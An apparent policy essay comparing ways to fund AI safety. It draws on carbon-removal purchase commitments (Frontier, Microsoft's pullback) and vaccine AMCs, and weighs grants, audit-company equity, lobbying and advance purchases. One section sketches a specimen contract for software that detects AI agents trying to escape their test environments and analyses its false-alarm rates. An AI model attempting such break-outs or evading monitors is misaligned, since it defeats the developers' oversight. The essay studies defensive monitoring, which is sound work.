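Companies that take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it for centuries have a similar commercial problem to companies trying to prevent AI catastrophes. Everyone shares the benefit, and few laws require anyone to pay for it. Carbon removal companies have still made sales since 2019, mostly because a few technology firms chose to buy.

Existing carbon prices are too low to create much demand for carbon removal. In 2025 an allowance to emit one tonne cost about $84 in the EU and $66 in the UK (Meissner, Burke and Taschini, 2026, *Carbon dioxide removal prices and the challenge of emissions trading system integration*). Removing a tonne cost buyers an average of $136 with biochar (charred plant matter that locks up carbon) and $593 with machines that filter the air, according to the limited public price data in *Voluntary demand for CDR*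 (Johnstone, Probst and colleagues, 2026). The UK plans to let emitters use removal credits instead of allowances by the end of 2029, but if emitters choose the cheaper option, almost none would use credits without a subsidy. The government therefore intends to pay sellers the difference between the removal price and the allowance price. Meissner and colleagues estimate that this would cost around $199 million a year for half a million tonnes.

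### A promise to buy

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy a product that meets a set standard, made before the product exists. The idea comes from vaccines. In the 2000s pneumococcal disease killed hundreds of thousands of people a year, but companies invested little in a new vaccine because most of those people lived in countries too poor to pay for one (Pinsent 2024, *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*). In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion AMC for pneumococcal vaccines. By 2020 the vaccines it supported had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives, according to the Center for Global Development. But manufacturers already had suitable vaccines well advanced in 2009, so the money did more to get vaccines made and delivered cheaply than to get them invented.

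Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey applied the idea to carbon removal in 2022, when they launched Frontier with $925 million (ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*). Frontier is a buyers' group owned by Stripe, a payments company, and is unrelated to the FRONTIER Act. Each member decides how much to spend, and Frontier pools the money and vets suppliers. *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* lists Frontier's criteria, which include storing carbon for more than 1,000 years, having a route to costing less than $100 a tonne, and removing carbon that would not have been removed anyway.

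Frontier gives early-stage companies between $250,000 and $1.5 million, mostly up front. More mature companies get an "offtake" of $10 million to $50 million, a contract to buy tonnes at an agreed price if and when the company delivers them. Members receive the tonnes but no shares.

In August 2025, for instance, Frontier (2025) announced a contract with Planetary, a company that adds alkaline minerals to seawater so that the ocean absorbs more carbon dioxide. The buyers will pay $31.3 million for 115,211 tonnes between 2026 and 2030:

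$31.3 million ÷ 115,211 tonnes ≈ $272 a tonne

If Planetary removes nothing, it gets nothing. In the meantime it can show the contract to investors and lenders as evidence of future revenue.

The vaccine commitment was open to any manufacturer whose product qualified. Frontier instead picks its suppliers and negotiates a price with each. Its experts can therefore turn down a project that meets the published criteria but looks unlikely to work, but this also means a company can't count on a sale by meeting them.

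### How much carbon removal have buyers received?

The figures for Frontier come from its public dashboard, *Progress*, and those for the whole market come from Meissner and colleagues and from Johnstone and colleagues.

| | Frontier, October 2026 | All durable carbon removal, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes contracted | 1.84 million | 45 million |
| Tonnes delivered | 92,000 (5%) | 0.5 million (1.2%) |
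| Price per tonne | About $370 on average | Averages from $127 to more than $1,000, depending on the method |

The low share delivered isn't yet a failure, because many contracts run to 2030 or beyond and more than two-thirds of Frontier's deliveries came in the past year. Frontier also says the field has grown from about a dozen companies in 2022 to hundreds.

Prices are more discouraging. Meissner and colleagues estimate from contracts for future delivery that the price of removal falls by only 1% each time the volume doubles, compared with about 20% for solar panels. After ten doublings, the price would be

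0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of where it started

against about 11% for solar panels. The estimate is rough, because most contracts don't disclose a price and some prices have risen simply because demand has. Power plants that burn plant matter and bury the carbon dioxide do better, at 8% per doubling. But four years of voluntary buying have not yet produced anything like the fall in solar prices that followed Germany's subsidies.

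### When one buyer is most of the market

Frontier is the second-largest buyer of carbon removal. Microsoft, the largest, has contracted 36.4 million tonnes, about twenty times as much as Frontier (S&P Global). Rink's *Durable CDR Market Update* (2026) estimates Microsoft's share of the market at 78.5% of all disclosed purchases up to April 2026, while the estimate from data compiled by Meissner and colleagues is 90%. Johnstone and colleagues called this concentration "a critical vulnerability".

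In April 2026 Microsoft employees began telling carbon removal developers that the company was pausing purchases, and told one that the reason was financial, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026). Microsoft replied three days later that its programme "has not ended" (Bloomberg's *Microsoft Rejects Speculation It’s Axing Its Carbon Business* (2026)). But Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026) reports that at least three developers had already heard that contracts under negotiation would not go ahead.

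Microsoft's existing contracts gave suppliers more protection. Giana Amador of the Carbon Removal Alliance, an industry group, said in Axios' *Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow* (2026) that those deals would shape the market for several years, since suppliers have yet to deliver much of what Microsoft agreed to buy. Smaller buyers also matter more than their share of contracts suggests. Rink found that customers other than Microsoft and Frontier's members contracted 17% of the tonnes but received 90% of deliveries.

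Governments are only partly filling the gap. Congress set aside about $116 million for carbon removal in 2026, including money for a federal purchasing programme (Carbon180). But the World Resources Institute's *As the US Carbon Dioxide Removal Market Retreats, Other Governments Step Up* describes cancelled projects to capture carbon from the air and delays to an earlier federal purchasing scheme. Rink doesn't expect policy to replace purchases on Microsoft's scale before 2029.

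Frontier's members, by contrast, committed another $915 million in June 2026, bringing the total to $1.8 billion. Anthropic was among the buyers. According to *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), Frontier plans 10 to 15 large contracts, lasting eight to ten years, and will favour projects where policy is likely to be paying for the carbon removal by the time the contract ends. It puts the eventual cost of removal at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, far more than companies will pay voluntarily. Voluntary buyers have been good at getting a technology out of the laboratory, but even the most committed now want to know which law will fund purchases after their contracts end.

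Donors to AI safety are in a similar position. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that the grantmaker, formerly called Open Philanthropy, and its main donor provide a large share of the field's philanthropic money. It estimates that climate philanthropy totaled $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, much of which depends on one donor's priorities.

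### Could an advance purchase work for AI safety?

Proposals to pay for AI safety results rather than effort date back to at least 2023, when *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* suggested rewards of millions or even billions of dollars for breakthroughs in fields such as interpretability. *Pulling on AI safety with money* argues that prizes on that scale would attract private investment, because investors could back contestants in exchange for shares. A team with a 10% chance at a $1 billion prize has an expected payout of $100 million, so it might well raise $20 million. A $10 million prize would not interest many venture funds.

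The Center for Global Development recommends this kind of funding for problems where the funder can describe the solution but can't tell who will find it. A self-driving car race that the US military's research agency ran in 2005 fit that description, because anyone could see which cars finished. Few goals in AI safety have such a clear test of success. A commenter on *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* mentions a group considering an advance commitment for "AI safety credits", but there is no unit of catastrophic AI risk for a credit to represent.

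*AI safety prizes* therefore recommends starting with hardware. It suggests, for example, a commitment to buy devices that restrict a data centre to inference, so that its chips can run finished AI models but not train new ones. Governments could use these to enforce a limit on training. The contract could specify the price and number of devices, and require that they withstand attacks by a team of experts with a set budget. The post offers little hope of describing a solution to the alignment problem in the same detail.

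Software for monitoring AI agents is somewhere between the two. The hypothetical contract below offers $10 million for a tool that could have helped stop the Hugging Face attack.

| Term | Specimen contract |
|---|---|
| Product | Software that reads records of what AI agents do and alerts staff when an agent tries to break out of its test environment |
| Test | An independent panel runs the software on 1,000 secret records, 200 of which contain a break-out attempt |
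| Pass mark | It catches at least 190 of the 200 attempts and raises a false alarm on no more than 8 of the other 800 records |
| Running cost | At most 5% of the computing power used by the work it monitors |
| Use | Two frontier developers run it on all their internal agents for a year |
| Payment | $2 million for passing the test and $8 million after the year of use |
| Deadline | The first supplier to pass by the end of 2029 |

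This looks precise, but a nearly useless product could pass the test. Suppose a developer's agents produce a million records a month and only 100 contain a real break-out attempt. Software that just meets the pass mark would catch 95 of them. It would also raise false alarms on 1% of the other 999,900 records, or about 10,000. The share of alerts that were real would be

95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

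so staff would have to check more than 100 alerts to find each real attempt, and would probably start ignoring them. The funders could demand a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 instead. But to be reasonably sure that a product met that standard, the panel would have to see it process about 300,000 harmless records without a single false alarm. Those records would have to come from developers, who guard them closely.

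The test could also go out of date before anyone passed it. A panel that wrote its 200 break-out attempts in 2027 might miss the methods that agents use in 2029. Funders may then have to pay for protection against an old problem unless the panel can change the test, but if it can, suppliers don't know what to build and have to trust the funders not to keep making it harder. Requiring a year of use reduces the risk that funders buy something nobody uses, but a developer could then cost the supplier $8 million by refusing to install good software.

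Even a perfect version of this contract would pay for catching break-outs rather than for reducing catastrophic risk, and the funders would have to judge how closely the two are related. Planetary's contract isn't simple either, because nobody can directly measure how much the ocean has removed, and the parties have to rely partly on models. But they agree on what a tonne is, so they can disagree only about how many Planetary has removed.

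Funders could reduce these problems by paying for smaller milestones along the way, as participants in a discussion on Pathways AI suggest. They could also copy Frontier and let experts choose among suppliers, which would help them avoid paying for a tool that passes on a technicality. But the more funders rely on judgement, the more an advance purchase resembles an ordinary grant.

### Four ways to spend $10 million

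| Use of the money | What $10 million might buy | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | About 16 projects | The research finds nothing, or nobody uses it |
| Shares in an audit company | A fifth of a company valued at $50 million | Too few clients |
| Support for laws and standards | 40 specialists for a year, at an invented $250,000 each | The law fails, or passes in a weak form |
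| Advance purchase | The monitoring software in the specimen contract | Nobody passes, or a poor product does |

The estimate for grants is based on The Alignment Project, a British-led research fund that gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Grants suit exploratory research, where nobody can describe the result in advance. Trout favours compulsory insurance for AI developers but still considers public grants essential for this kind of research, because insurers would have no reason to pay for speculative techniques that don't affect the products they cover.

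Grants can also pay for the tests that other approaches need. Coefficient Giving funded Cybench and LAB-Bench, two sets of tasks that evaluators now use to check models for hacking and biological risks before release. A funder writing an advance purchase contract, or a state writing an audit law, could build on tests like these. But Manifund (2025), a platform that funds AI safety projects, complains that grants are very slow and are "budgeted to cost, not value", so a researcher with a brilliant result receives no more than one whose project fails.

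Support for laws has the widest range of possible results. By the earlier estimates, if the FRONTIER Act replaced state laws, it would increase the market for required outside safety work by about $17 million to $184 million a year. Suppose $10 million of policy work made the act one percentage point more likely to pass. Over ten years, the expected increase in demand would be

0.01 × $17 million × 10 = $1.7 million to 0.01 × $184 million × 10 = $18.4 million

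so the money might or might not create more demand than it cost. One percentage point is a guess, and most of the demand would have little value if the audits were poor. US tax law largely bars private foundations from paying for lobbying, though they can fund research and help write technical standards. Coefficient Giving adds that policy groups need money from several donors, including some who share their politics, because legislators look at who is paying. A new donor can therefore be worth more to such a group than the same amount from an existing one.

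An advantage of an advance purchase is that the funder keeps most of the money until somebody succeeds, though the wait can be long. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) lists 18 prizes for technical achievements. Twelve had winners, after a median of three years, and two were never awarded.

### What would an audit company be worth without a law?

Suppose the funder uses its $10 million to buy a fifth of an AI audit company. The calculation rests on these assumptions, all invented:

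- The company earns $10 million a year from clients who buy audits voluntarily.
- A federal audit law would create a market of $125 million a year, near the middle of the earlier range for the FRONTIER Act, and the company would win 40% of it.
- It keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, and a buyer would pay ten times its yearly profit.
- The funder sells its shares after seven years, and the company issues no new ones in the meantime.

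| $ million | No federal law | Federal audit law |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from voluntary clients | 10 | 10 |
| Revenue created by the law | 0 | 50 |
| Yearly profit | 2 | 12 |
| Value of the company | 20 | 120 |
| Value of the funder's fifth | 4 | 24 |

If *p* is the probability that Congress passes the law in time, the funder breaks even on average when

24*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 10

20*p* = 6

*p* = 30%

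A funder that only wants its money back should therefore invest if it thinks the law has a better than 30% chance of passing. One that wants a return of 5% a year needs $14.1 million after seven years, which raises the break-even probability to about 50%. A venture fund that wants to triple its money needs $30 million, which is more than the shares would be worth even if the law passed.

The size of the market matters just as much. At the low end of the earlier estimate, the FRONTIER Act would create about $18 million of work a year. Even if the law passed, the funder's shares would be worth only about $7 million, so the funder would lose money either way. At the high end, $220 million a year, the break-even probability falls to about 17%.

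The share price also depends on how likely investors think the law is to pass. A $50 million valuation makes sense to other investors only if they too think the law has about a 30% chance of passing. If they thought it had a 60% chance, the company would be valued at $80 million and the funder's $10 million would buy only an eighth of it. So the funder gains on average only if it predicts what Congress will do better than other investors do, which those who bet on an American carbon market before Scott Brown's election failed to do.

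### Investors who want a law to pass

In this example, the funder's shares are worth $20 million more if Congress passes the law. Each percentage point added to the law's chance of passing is worth $200,000 to the funder, so it could spend $900,000 on lobbying that raised that chance by five points and still expect to profit. It would gain just as much from a law that required pointless audits, and even more from one with licensing rules that kept competitors out.

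Some investors plan to combine investing with advocacy for regulation. Mike Kubzansky, the outgoing head of the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network, has been setting up a fund and an investor network that would back AI auditing and safety companies and call for regulation, according to ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI*. Omidyar Network and two other foundations also bought $5 million of shares in Anthropic, which have since risen in value to roughly $150 million. These foundations therefore have a financial interest in how strictly governments regulate AI developers.

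Legislators need to know who profits from audit rules, even though a financial interest doesn't make someone wrong and developers have far more money at stake when they lobby against audits. A funder could publish its holdings, leave advocacy to organisations that own no shares in safety companies, or promise to give away any profit. It could also argue for rules that would hurt its own audit company, such as the random assignment of auditors at fixed fees that worked in Gujarat. The company would then be more believable than one whose owners wanted only a bigger market.

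### Would the money change anything?

A funder may also pay for work that would have happened anyway. If developers would have bought half of the monitoring software themselves, a $10 million purchase adds only $5 million of safety work. The developers can then spend what they save on making their AI more capable, as in the earlier model of their spending. Equity has the same problem, since an audit company that is a good investment at $50 million can probably find other investors, and the funder's money may only replace theirs.

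Frontier refuses to buy carbon removal that would have happened without it. An AI funder could ask developers what they already plan to buy and pay only for purchases beyond that, though developers would have a reason to understate their plans. A safer option is to fund work with little commercial value to any developer, such as public tests for biological risks. Grants usually suit this work better than buying shares in a company, because the company needs paying customers.

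### What if the law comes too late?

Even if the FRONTIER Act passed quickly, the largest developers might not need a licensed verifier until mid-2029. If AI keeps improving at the faster pace that METR found at Anthropic, the most dangerous models may be built before auditors are in place. In that case, shares held for seven years and contracts that pay out in 2029 look even worse.

This is a good reason to put more money into things that can start immediately, such as grants to existing research teams or purchases of monitoring tools that developers could install now. It is a weaker reason to avoid policy work altogether, because some deadlines are close. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, and nobody has yet written detailed standards for them. A group that received a grant in early 2027 and published a good standard by the end of that year could influence those audits without any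 new law.
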